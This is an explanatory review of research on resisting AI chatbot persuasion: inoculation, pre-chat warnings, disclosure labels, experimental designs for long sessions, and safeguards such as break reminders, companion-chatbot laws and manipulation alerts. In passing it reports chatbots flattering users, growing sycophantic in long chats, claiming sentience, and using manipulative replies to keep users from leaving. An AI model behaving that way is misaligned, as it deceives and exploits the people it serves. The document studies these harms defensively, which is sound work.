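In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested inoculation on beliefs that people seldom hear disputed, such as the belief that brushing your teeth is good for you. Some of their 130 students prepared with arguments for the belief, while others worked with weak arguments against it and refutations of those arguments. When the students later read a stronger attack, the refutations protected the belief better than the supporting arguments did.

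*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) describes two components of an inoculation. One is threat, the recognition that one's view is open to attack, which motivates people to defend it. The other is refutation in advance, which gives them arguments to defend it with. An inoculation for the woman might begin by warning her that someone may tell her melatonin is dangerous. It would then present a weak version of the claim, such as that the body stops making any hormone a person takes as a pill, and explain that this is true of some hormones but not all.

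In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research on inoculation and confirmed that it protects people better than supporting arguments do. It protected them about equally well against arguments the treatment had covered and arguments it had not. But they found no sign that people who felt more threatened resisted persuasion more, so the theory's claim about threat has weaker support than its claim about refutation.

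Compton and colleagues note that the person must already hold the view that the inoculation is meant to protect, and that whoever writes the inoculation must know some of the arguments the person will meet. Both conditions are hard to meet with a chatbot, which can argue about anything, and nobody could prepare a user for every false claim it might make. Teaching people to recognise general tactics would apply more widely, but *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lessons about specific content had larger effects than lessons about tactics.

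#### Decay and boosters

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments, with 11,759 people in total, to see how quickly inoculation wears off. One used a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, and another used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation. The other three used videos about emotionally manipulative language. Some people received a booster (a repeat or a reminder) after eight or nine days.

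| Inoculation | Effect right after (standard deviations) | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (largest experiment) | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44, with a reminder of the lesson |

The protection from the text roughly halved in eight days and then faded more slowly. The video's effect was small from the start but lasted in the experiment shown here. Elsewhere in the series it faded within two weeks, and Maertens and colleagues think that answering test questions can act as a booster. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that is consistent with this. The benefits of a 15-minute game wore off within two months, but lasted three when the researchers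 kept testing people.

How much people remembered predicted the lesson's remaining protection better than how motivated they felt. A booster video that went over the manipulative tactic again restored the full effect. With a booster that only reminded people of the danger of misinformation, the effect was 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 with no booster.

Inoculation can have weak effects for much longer. Compton and colleagues describe a study that followed schoolchildren for up to 84 weeks after they watched inoculation videos about smoking. The videos still had a weak effect on the children's attitudes, but none on whether they intended to smoke.

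### Warnings before a chat with a persuasive AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Before the conversation, some read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. The model then argued against the participant's view, or in a random direction if the participant had started near the middle.

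The warning cut attitude change by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. Among people who had not seen it, attitudes shifted by about 8 points out of 100. In the second experiment, one group also learned which side the model would argue for. This made no detectable difference, but with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The warning may have removed more than 48% of the persuasion. The model usually argued against people's starting positions, so part of the 8-point change was probably extreme answers moving back toward the middle when people answered a second time. A warning cannot prevent that movement, so any reduction must have come from the rest of the change.

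The warning reduced trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. It seems to have made people warier of this conversation but not of AI in general.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 British participants in which an "AI-generated" label alone made no difference. Another group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Their views moved by 6.3 points, about half the 12.6 points among people who saw neither.

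People had little to learn from the label, since 98% or 99% of each group knew that they had talked with an AI. Three in ten of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People could not have known the instructions beforehand, and those who read them reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not detectably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice, so they had not just avoided the arguments by leaving. However, the researchers asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so some people may have reported more of it because they had not changed their minds.

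### Why a "Sponsored" label did so little

A notice was much less effective in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be sponsored. On an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was told to promote them.

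In another version of the task, the researchers told people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each of these with a "Sponsored" label. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. Compared with the search page, the notice removed about 15% of the chatbot's influence:

(61.2 − 55.5) ÷ (61.2 − 22.4) = 5.7 ÷ 38.8 ≈ 0.15

The 5.7-point difference could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large as 12 or 13 points, only about a third of the chatbot's influence.

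The results of the chatbot experiments therefore vary widely. The partisan warning below is the strongest one that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested.

| What people saw | What the conversation was about | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | Policy issues | None detectable |
| "Sponsored" label and briefing | Choosing a book | About 15%, possibly none |
| Partisan warning about ChatGPT | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
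| General warning that AI can persuade and mislead | Political issues | 48% |
| The chatbot's instructions | Policy issues | About 50% |

New information cannot explain all of this, because the shoppers did learn something new about their chatbot's purpose. Someone with an opinion about housing can respond to a warning by recalling the reasons for that opinion, but the shoppers had no opinions to defend about dozens of unfamiliar novels. They also had little to lose by following the chatbot, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no worse than the others. The shoppers may have fully understood the notice and not minded.

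Some participants did mind when the researchers later told them which books were sponsored. They had already been offered a dollar in exchange for their book, and when they were offered the swap again after the reveal, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points, even among people who had seen the labels all along. Those people had been better at identifying the books the chatbot favoured than people without labels, but they still scored only 35.1%, compared with 17.9%. Many had evidently not connected the label with the chatbot's advice, perhaps because people have learned from years of online advertising to overlook the word "Sponsored".

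Like the people in the political experiments, the woman has a view to defend. But she knows so little about hormones that she may be no better able to question the chatbot's reasons than a reader choosing among unfamiliar books.

### Teaching people tactics and failure modes

Lessons about tactics might help when a person knows too little to dispute a claim. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined and sorted the tactics in them into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They then ran an experiment with 749 American adults, some of whom read about the tactics and practised spotting them. Some of this group also read a reminder that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. All participants rated how believable 20 claims were, of which 7 were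 true and 13 were falsehoods written by an AI.

The lesson with the reminder widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could be chance. The gap grew by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 for claims on familiar ones. That is mildly encouraging for the woman, who has never heard the claim about melatonin. But people rarely applied what they had learned. They named one of the tactics in 4.1% of their explanations for rating false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had no lesson. A chatbot can also mislead someone with a plain, calm statement about hormones that uses no recognisable tactic.

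Participants in that experiment judged isolated claims and did not talk with a chatbot. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, comes closer to the problem by proposing to inoculate people against the ways AI systems fail. Students on a course would experience these failures, including flattery that confirms a mistaken belief, in a controlled setting. Komissarov argues that being fooled once teaches people more than hearing that it can happen.

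The proposal addresses a gap in ordinary inoculation, which offers little protection against a chatbot that agrees with everything. But Komissarov describes the proposal as untested. So far, the only support is informal observation of students who first accepted AI output uncritically, then became frustrated with it and finally trusted it more selectively. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether they learned this from the course or just from using AI for a few months. Komissarov also suspects that brief lessons, which can work against misinformation, may be too shallow here.

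### Whether warnings also blunt accurate persuasion

Chatbots also change people's minds for the better, for instance by correcting conspiracy beliefs. A warning that halves a chatbot's influence could halve this benefit too, unless people become better at telling good arguments from bad. The two political experiments did not compare sound arguments with unsound ones, so they cannot show whether people improved at this. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to test the effect on beneficial persuasion.

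DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment directly supports the worry. Their chatbot defended the view of most economists, so the warning that reduced its influence left more people believing something false. Wood and Quinn's explanation of forewarning predicts this, since people on the defensive look for reasons to keep whatever view they have. If the woman's chatbot had correctly told her that she was taking several times the dose she needed, a warning might have led her to dismiss that too.

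Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning could also urge people to think carefully about the issue. This might lead people to react somewhat less defensively and scrutinize the arguments more. Researchers could test this by comparing how warned and unwarned people respond to strong and weak arguments.

Lessons may reduce belief in true claims less than warnings do. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, average believability ratings for true claims were 5.08 to 5.09 in every group, whether or not people had studied the tactics. However, Guo and colleagues also cite a reanalysis in which inoculation games made people more sceptical but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

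*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) found that inoculation can make people more selective about sources. Participants read stories in which a source retracted a false detail. Uninoculated participants continued to rely on the detail to the same extent whether or not that source was reliable. Inoculated participants relied on it less, but only when the source of the correction was both expert and trustworthy. This caution would suit a chatbot user well, since it leaves her open to correction by her doctor.

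How much the lost benefit matters depends on the chatbot. A warning is worth having before a conversation with a chatbot set up to push a position, but it could do harm if the chatbot's advice mostly corrects people's mistakes. Showing people the chatbot's instructions is better targeted, because it raises suspicion only when there are instructions to persuade. However, it relies on the operator to disclose them honestly, and it would also make people suspicious of a truthful health campaign. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

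### Whether protection would last two hours

None of this evidence covers a warning given two hours before a false claim, so any conclusion about conversations that long is an inference. Orchinik and Rand required only three exchanges, and the chats in the British experiment had two to six turns. Wood and Quinn included only experiments in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning.

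Forgetting is probably the smaller problem, at least for a lesson. The protection from the climate text fell from 0.74 to 0.38 standard deviations in eight days. At a steady rate of decline, that means it halved about every 8.5 days, and the loss over two hours would be tiny:

share lost = 1 − 2^(−2 hours ÷ 8.5 days) ≈ 0.7%

The real decline must be faster at first, because a steady decline would have left only 0.07 after 29 days, and Maertens and colleagues found 0.28. But even a loss ten times as fast would leave more than 90% of the protection at eleven o'clock that night, so a person who learned in the afternoon how to check a medical claim should still know how.

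A bare warning is probably easier to disrupt, because it gives people little to remember and works mainly by making them think. In three experiments that Wood and Quinn analysed, people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect. Wood and Quinn suggest that the task kept people from preparing a defence. People had probably not forgotten the warning. Two hours of talking about work and family could have the same effect, and the experiments on cognitive load suggest that people also raise fewer objections to an argument when they are busy with another task.

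The three experiments are weak evidence. They included only 81 warned people in total, and two came from the team that found suspiciously large effects when people had no distracting task. In Hass and Grady's experiment, warnings still reduced persuasion after people had filled in a short questionnaire and waited.

How well a warning works probably depends largely on how the persuasion begins. If a chatbot argues from the start and keeps going, each new argument reminds a warned user of what she read. If it is pleasant and useful for an hour and a half first, she may decide the warning was a false alarm. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* acknowledges that people could also stop noticing a warning they see before every chat.

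Keeping a notice on the screen might not solve this, since the "Sponsored" labels were visible throughout the shopping task and had little effect. The British experiment also kept a banner on the screen, so we cannot tell from it how well people would have resisted without one. The booster experiments suggest that reminding people what to look for would help more than repeatedly warning them of a threat.

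A warning might protect people for longer if it led them to make a decision straight away. Compton and colleagues compare inoculation with if-then plans, in which people decide in advance what they will do in a particular situation. Such plans have helped people adopt healthier habits. The woman could decide at nine that if the chatbot tells her to change a medicine, she will ask a pharmacist first. At eleven she would only have to notice that the chatbot was telling her to stop taking a pill, without needing to feel suspicious or have counterarguments ready. None of the chatbot experiments tested this.

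## How to test whether resistance falls during a session

The experiment that randomly assigned session length had no sessions longer than 15 minutes, so it can't show what happens in a second hour. Google DeepMind and Anthropic test whether their models can manipulate people, but the tests they published in 2026 did not compare short conversations with long ones.

### What current evaluations measure

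*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option, while others turned over cards that favoured the same option. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment.

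Participants who chatted had to complete at least five exchanges. The studies compare subjects, countries and instructions to the model, but not session lengths. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship as a setting that may still need study. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as a capability that people could misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) describes evaluations like these as the foundation for how it tests its models.

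In the policy conversations, a model told to use tactics such as guilt and fear used them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model with the same goal but no such instructions. Yet the two did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's views. Counting a chatbot's manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test without human participants. A version of the model with less safety training ran simulated social media campaigns lasting several weeks, such as one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. Claude also played the people it was trying to influence. The model's median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32.

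Anthropic still called the result inconclusive. Its threshold for dangerous manipulation depends partly on whether a person comes to trust the model during an interaction and whether a changed belief lasts, and tests on simulated people cannot show either.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, singles out influence through "multi-turn interactions" and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Its definition does not distinguish a conversation of five turns from one of five hundred. The text also lists large enough samples and measured statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation.

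Records of ordinary use could help. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the European Commission's AI Office discussed using such information to complement pre-release tests. Records can show how long people talk, but not how the length affects them, because people choose when to stop.

### Why simulated users are not enough

Two-hour conversations with people are slow and expensive to study. One alternative is to have a language model play the user. Han, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for shorter debates in *Ψ-Bench*, giving each simulated "client" a personality and a way of speaking. In one experiment, five models each had six exchanges with the clients, and a judge scored their persuasiveness after each exchange. DeepSeek-v3.2 played both the clients and the judge. The stronger persuaders' scores kept rising, while the scores of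 the weaker models, which sometimes repeated themselves, levelled off earlier.

A client's score could rise without its resistance falling, because the client had received more arguments by the sixth exchange. The simulated clients also matched people only roughly. Five people held 50 conversations with one persuader, and Han and colleagues repeated the conversations with clients modelled on those people's descriptions of themselves. The persuasion scores from the two sets correlated at only about .45.

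Moore and colleagues, who had people rate their belief after every message, found a stranger failure in simulated users. The belief ratings of ordinary language models playing the user changed more when a persuader simply repeated that a claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the point. In one case about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated user's rating by 89 points out of 100, compared with less than 1 point for GPT-5's arguments.

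Moore and colleagues also built a more realistic simulated user, which keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them after each argument. For an argument in favour of a belief, the rule is roughly:

new odds of the belief = old odds × (1 + force × support)

Support measures how clearly the argument favours the belief. Force depends on how relevant the argument is and how well its style suits the simulated person. The rule doesn't account for tiredness or the length of the conversation, so the same argument has the same force in the second minute and the second hour.

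An ordinary language model standing in for a human participant doesn't tire or become absorbed. A researcher can tell it to act exhausted, but its replies will then reflect how its training text portrays exhausted people. It might also agree more as the conversation grows, since models can become more sycophantic in long exchanges, and a researcher could mistake this for falling human resistance.

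### Separating trust from weaker scrutiny

Researchers could randomly assign participants to a short chat or a long, absorbing one. The chatbot would then argue for the same proposal with everyone, on a topic that had not come up in the chat. Half of each group would get strong arguments and half weak ones, as in the distraction experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock.

Suppose the proposal is that pharmacists should review every adult's medicines once a year. The strong version might be that a review could catch dangerous combinations, because a patient's doctors may not know what the others have prescribed. The weak version might be that many pharmacies already have chairs.

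The researchers should write both versions of the argument beforehand and have the chatbot present them word for word. If the chatbot composed its own argument, the long conversation could change the argument as well as the reader's resistance to it.

The following numbers are invented. They show the average shift toward the proposal, on a 100-point scale, in three possible situations.

| Situation | Strong argument | Weak argument | Gap |
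|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | +12 | +2 | 10 |
| Long chat, less scrutiny | +11 | +5 | 6 |
| Long chat, more trust but equal scrutiny | +15 | +5 | 10 |

If the long chat weakens scrutiny, the gap shrinks. If people trust the chatbot more but examine its reasons as carefully as before, both arguments gain 3 points and the gap stays the same.

An experimenter who used only the weak argument would see its effect rise from 2 points to 5 with either more trust or less scrutiny, and could not tell which had changed. Averaging the effects of the strong and weak arguments would make less scrutiny, the more worrying change, harder to detect. The average would rise only from 7 points to 8 with less scrutiny, compared with 7 to 10 with more trust.

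Trust and scrutiny could also change together. If the long chat produced shifts of +14 and +8, people would accept more overall and distinguish less between good and bad reasons.

Some participants could read the argument on a plain page unrelated to the chatbot. Those who are tired should scrutinise the page less carefully too, while those who have only come to trust the chatbot should read it as carefully as ever.

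### How many people the experiment needs

The experiment compares two gaps, and chance differences in all four groups affect the result. Let n be the number of people in each group and σ the standard deviation of their ratings. The variance of each group's average is σ²/n. The quantity to estimate is:

(strong − weak after a short chat) − (strong − weak after a long chat)

The variances of the four averages add up to 4σ²/n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of that, or 2σ/√n.

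Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The true change in the gap, δ, then has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach statistical significance, and another 0.84 ensure that four experiments in five get there. This gives:

δ = 2.8 × 2σ/√n, so n = (5.6σ/δ)²

In the invented example, the gap shrinks by 4 points. If σ is 20, each of the four groups needs 28² = 784 people, for a total of 3,136. Halving δ to 2 points quadruples the total to 12,544. Detecting a simple 4-point difference between two groups would take only 784 people altogether.

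Small experiments are therefore almost useless for this purpose. Moore and colleagues sorted the changing beliefs of 84 people into patterns. With that many people, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 24 points or more, which is more than twice the entire gap after a short chat.

Giving each person a strong argument on one topic and a weak one on another would cut the total to 1,568 or fewer. But people who notice the weak argument might read the next one more suspiciously.

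### Elapsed time and people who leave

If the short-chat group received the argument after ten minutes and the long-chat group after two hours, the long-chat group might also be more tired, as people might be after two hours of any activity. A better comparison would have the short-chat group read a novel or play a game alone for an hour and 50 minutes and then chat for ten minutes. If they scrutinized the argument as weakly as the long-chat group did, the weak scrutiny would not be specific to long conversations.

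But a novel can also absorb people, and a dull game might tire them more than chatting would. Using both activities would help separate these effects, but the extra group would require another 1,568 people, with half assigned to each argument.

Even the basic version, with 3,136 people for two hours each, would take 6,272 hours in total. At about $16 an hour, the median that Moore and colleagues' participants earned in text conversations, this would cost roughly $100,000. The total time is still achievable, because it equals less than five minutes for each of the 76,977 people in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

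Keeping people in the experiment may be harder. Suppose half the participants are careful readers, with a gap of 16 points between strong and weak arguments, and the other half are uncritical, with a gap of 4, so the average gap is 10. If half the careful readers get bored and leave the long chat, the average gap among those who remain is 8, even though nobody's scrutiny has changed.

Researchers could limit this problem by sending the argument to the people who left and counting their answers with their original group's. They could also withhold payment from anyone who leaves early, but then the long-chat group would include bored people who would normally have closed the app.

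Routine quality checks can also remove people the test needs to include. Moore and colleagues excluded participants whose messages averaged fewer than 10 characters or whose replies took less than 5 seconds on average. That makes sense for a ten-minute task, but in a two-hour chat it could exclude people who had become too tired to scrutinise what they read.

### Other signs of weaker scrutiny

After reading the argument, participants could list the thoughts they had while reading it. Coders who did not know how long each person had chatted would count the objections. Tired people may list fewer thoughts of every kind, so the share of thoughts that are objections would be more informative than the number.

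Researchers could also track users' disagreement turn by turn. They should count disagreements per disputable claim, because a chatbot that has started agreeing with the user leaves the user little to dispute. The count will still miss disagreement that users don't voice.

Planted errors would test attention more directly. The chatbot could make a harmless mistake that most adults can catch, such as writing that a 40-minute journey starting at 9:30 ends at 10:20. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the mistake after 10 minutes or after 110. The chatbot should also make some surprising but true statements. If people question both the errors and the true statements less often late in the session, they may have become less willing to object to anything, without getting worse at telling true from false.

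Belief tracing would show when opinions move during the session. Asking each person only once, at a randomly chosen turn, would keep earlier ratings from influencing later ones but would require more participants.

A tired participant might also report agreement just to finish, so it would help to measure a choice that requires giving something up. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, people compared invented supplements, such as a sleep aid that worked quickly but could leave them groggy. The chats and cards had different effects on which supplement people said they preferred, but no detectably different effect on whether people would give up part of their bonus to try one.

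A follow-up a few weeks later could provide further evidence. If the long chat weakens scrutiny, its effects on opinion should fade faster than those of the short chat. Researchers would need to compare the share of each group's original shift that remains, since the original shifts may differ in size.

### When the gap between strong and weak arguments misleads

A smaller gap does not always mean less scrutiny. If people are too tired to follow the argument, neither version will have much effect, so shifts of +5 and +1, for example, would give a gap of only 4. A few questions about the message's content would show whether people had taken it in. A small gap could also come from people who are determined to reject the proposal and search both versions for flaws.

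The labels "strong" and "weak" also depend on other people's judgement, because researchers usually choose the arguments by asking a separate group how convincing they are. The experiment can then show whether a long chat makes participants respond less like that group, but not whether either group reasons well.

This test could miss what happened to the woman with the melatonin, since she could weigh the chatbot's reason carefully and still not check whether it was true. A search button beside the chat would let researchers see whether people check claims less often as the session goes on.

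The design also does not test whether the user and chatbot reinforce each other, because the argument does not build on the user's own idea. To test that, researchers would have to randomly vary how readily the chatbot agrees with people's own ideas and measure how certain people become of them.

### Protecting the participants

Researchers cannot ethically have a chatbot tell people to stop taking their medicine to see whether they obey. Akbulut and colleagues avoided real harm by inventing the supplements, investment funds and charities in their studies. Afterwards they debriefed participants with a video and written instructions, then gave them a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

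Debriefing can conflict with a delayed follow-up. Once people learn that an argument was deliberately weak, the researchers can no longer measure how long its effect would have lasted. They could correct the planted errors immediately and discuss the argument about pharmacists a few weeks later, as long as believing it in the meantime would do no harm.

Informed consent also complicates the test, because telling participants that the chatbot may try to persuade them, as researchers should, forewarns them. The warning could fade more during two hours of friendly chat than during two hours of reading a novel, in which case the experiment would partly measure how long the warning lasts. Obtaining consent several days earlier might reduce this difference, but participants would be less likely to remember what they had agreed to.

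The researchers should also exclude people who are in a mental health crisis or have a history of psychosis or mania, and stop a session if someone becomes distressed. But some of these people may be the most vulnerable to long conversations, so finding no effect in everyone else would not show that such conversations are safe for those excluded.

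## Breaks, reminders and other safeguards during use

Companies and lawmakers have introduced safeguards without waiting for such a test. Some chatbots suggest breaks, and laws in New York, California and China require notices during some long conversations. Researchers have also tried alerts that appear when a chatbot writes something manipulative, and instructions that make the model more truthful. Whether a safeguard can help depends on why people stop resisting persuasion. A break may restore someone who is tired, but it won't protect her from a false claim she would have believed even when rested.

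### Breaks and session limits

In August 2025 OpenAI began interrupting long ChatGPT sessions to ask users whether it was a good time for a break. Users could dismiss the reminder and carry on. Character.AI had already begun telling users when they had spent an hour on the platform. In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chat for people under 18, after capping it at two hours a day.

A break gives a tired or absorbed person time to recover. It also gives anyone time to check a claim or ask someone else about it, which would help even if fatigue turned out to have no effect on persuasion. A reminder that the user dismisses in a second doesn't give them time for either. Short interruptions may even make people more receptive to persuasion, as they did in Kupor and Tormala's experiments.

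A break also leaves the chat history unchanged. If the woman with the melatonin returns to the same chat after making tea, the chatbot will base its next reply on two hours of shared theorising about her pill. Starting a new chat should therefore help more than resting when the user and chatbot have been reinforcing each other. This is an inference from how models behave, not a finding from people who took such a break.

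#### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), the text of the law, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear when an interaction begins, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The governor's announcement, reprinted by Flack Broadcasting, describes the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", but the notice does not have to suggest a break.

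California's SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The final law omits two requirements from an earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed. That version would have given every user a reminder every three hours and required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more.

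On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed another law, SB 1119. It imposes time limits on minors' use of chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must remind users to watch the time.

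Lawyers differ on who must receive this reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence. But in the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the reminder has its own sentence with no such condition, and Just Security also describes it as applying regardless of age. On that reading, the three laws would treat the woman's evening quite differently:

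| Law | Who gets the notice | What it tells them | How often | When the woman would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | The chatbot is not human | At the start, then every three hours | 9 p.m. and midnight |
| California (SB 243) | Known minors | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Every three hours | Not required |
| China | All users | Watch the time | Every two hours | Just after 11 p.m. |

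Neither California's law nor the experiments on persuasion give a reason for choosing three hours. In many of the experiments, chatbots changed opinions within ten minutes, but none had conversations long enough to show whether resistance changes in the second or third hour. Companion sessions average 3.5 minutes worldwide, so most would end long before either limit.

The reminder intervals make more sense as a way to reach the few people whose sessions are extremely long. Even then, the timing depends on what counts as one session, and SB 243 does not define how long a pause must be before a new session begins. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes every evening for three months would never trigger a timed reminder, however attached they became.

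Two other parts of the Chinese rules govern the chatbot's behaviour, regardless of how long someone has been using it. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from continuing the conversation to keep them there. That would prohibit the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Article 8 forbids catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent, which addresses mutual reinforcement more directly than a timer does. However, "excessively" is hard to measure, and the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health.

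### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A reminder that the chatbot is software could help someone who has begun to treat it as a friend. A person who lets a doubtful claim pass to avoid offending the chatbot might be more willing to question the claim after such a reminder.

Most adults, though, already know they are talking with an AI. In the British experiment on AI labels, nearly everyone knew this, and the label made no detectable difference to persuasion. Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough, knew it too. With a reminder every three hours, he would have seen about 100 of them during his 300 hours of conversation, but what he needed to hear was that the theory was wrong.

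People can also be influenced by something they could not mistake for a human. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, had Americans talk about sustainable shopping with a text chatbot or one of four speaking avatars, including a beluga whale. A control group had no conversation. Everyone then chose between four pairs of products. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with the whale chose 0.49 more sustainable products on average, and those who had talked with the three human-looking avatars chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more. The text chatbot had no effect. Participants did not spend any money, so the choices were easy to make.

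Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI might even weaken their resistance to persuasion. Tomaino and Jung found that people argued less with a partner they believed to be an AI, and Lu and colleagues found that readers thought an AI less biased than a human source. A reminder could strengthen either effect.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the effects of technology on health, argue that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could also do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them or gossip. Others have nobody else to talk to, and the reminders could make them feel more alone. The argument is plausible, but only an experiment comparing attached users with and without reminders could show how often this harm happens.

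The reminders may be more useful where the chatbot itself creates the confusion. In the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, the chatbots often presented themselves as sentient. But one notice every three hours is a weak safeguard against that, and telling users that a chatbot is "not human" does not contradict its claim to be a conscious machine. Training the model not to make such claims would address the cause of the confusion.

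A reminder could instead give people useful information. Orchinik and Rand's pre-chat warning explained how models mislead people, and it cut persuasion by about half. A notice at eleven o'clock that chatbots can be confidently wrong about medicines would at least give the woman a reason to ask a pharmacist. It is unknown whether such a notice would work in the middle of a long session.

### Alerts when a manipulative message appears

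A timed notice appears whether or not anything is wrong. An alert can appear next to the message the user needs to question, by which point she may have forgotten a warning given at the start of the conversation. Such alerts make sense if people lower their guard as they talk, because users don't have to notice the problem themselves.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested such alerts with 150 Americans. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them ten times. At one point it described a hotel warmly and at length, but gave only one plain sentence to a cheaper, better-rated hotel nearby. At other points it flattered the user, claimed to have memories of its own or slipped in a topic the user hadn't raised. After each attempt, participants could accept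 or reject what it was promoting.

For some participants, a second model checked every exchange for manipulation. When it detected any, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider. Some participants could dismiss the alert, while others had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups received only a briefing on the tactics beforehand.

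| Safeguard | Manipulative suggestions people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert differed reliably from no safeguard. With 30 people in each group, the 18-point reduction has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between the dismissable alert and the briefings could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that interrupting people works better than preparing them.

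Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The alerts changed what people chose, but those who saw them flagged no more messages than the control group. They may have seen no point in flagging what the dog had already pointed out. They may also have just followed the dog's hints, which would mean they deferred to a second AI and scrutinised the first no more carefully than before. The measure of compliance covered only manipulative suggestions, so it cannot show whether the alerts also put people off good ones.

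False alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use. The second model raised about four alerts per person on the 18 replies that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. At that rate, an honest conversation with 100 replies would trigger about 22 alerts. People tolerated the alerts for half an hour in a paid study, but at home many would turn them off or learn to ignore them.

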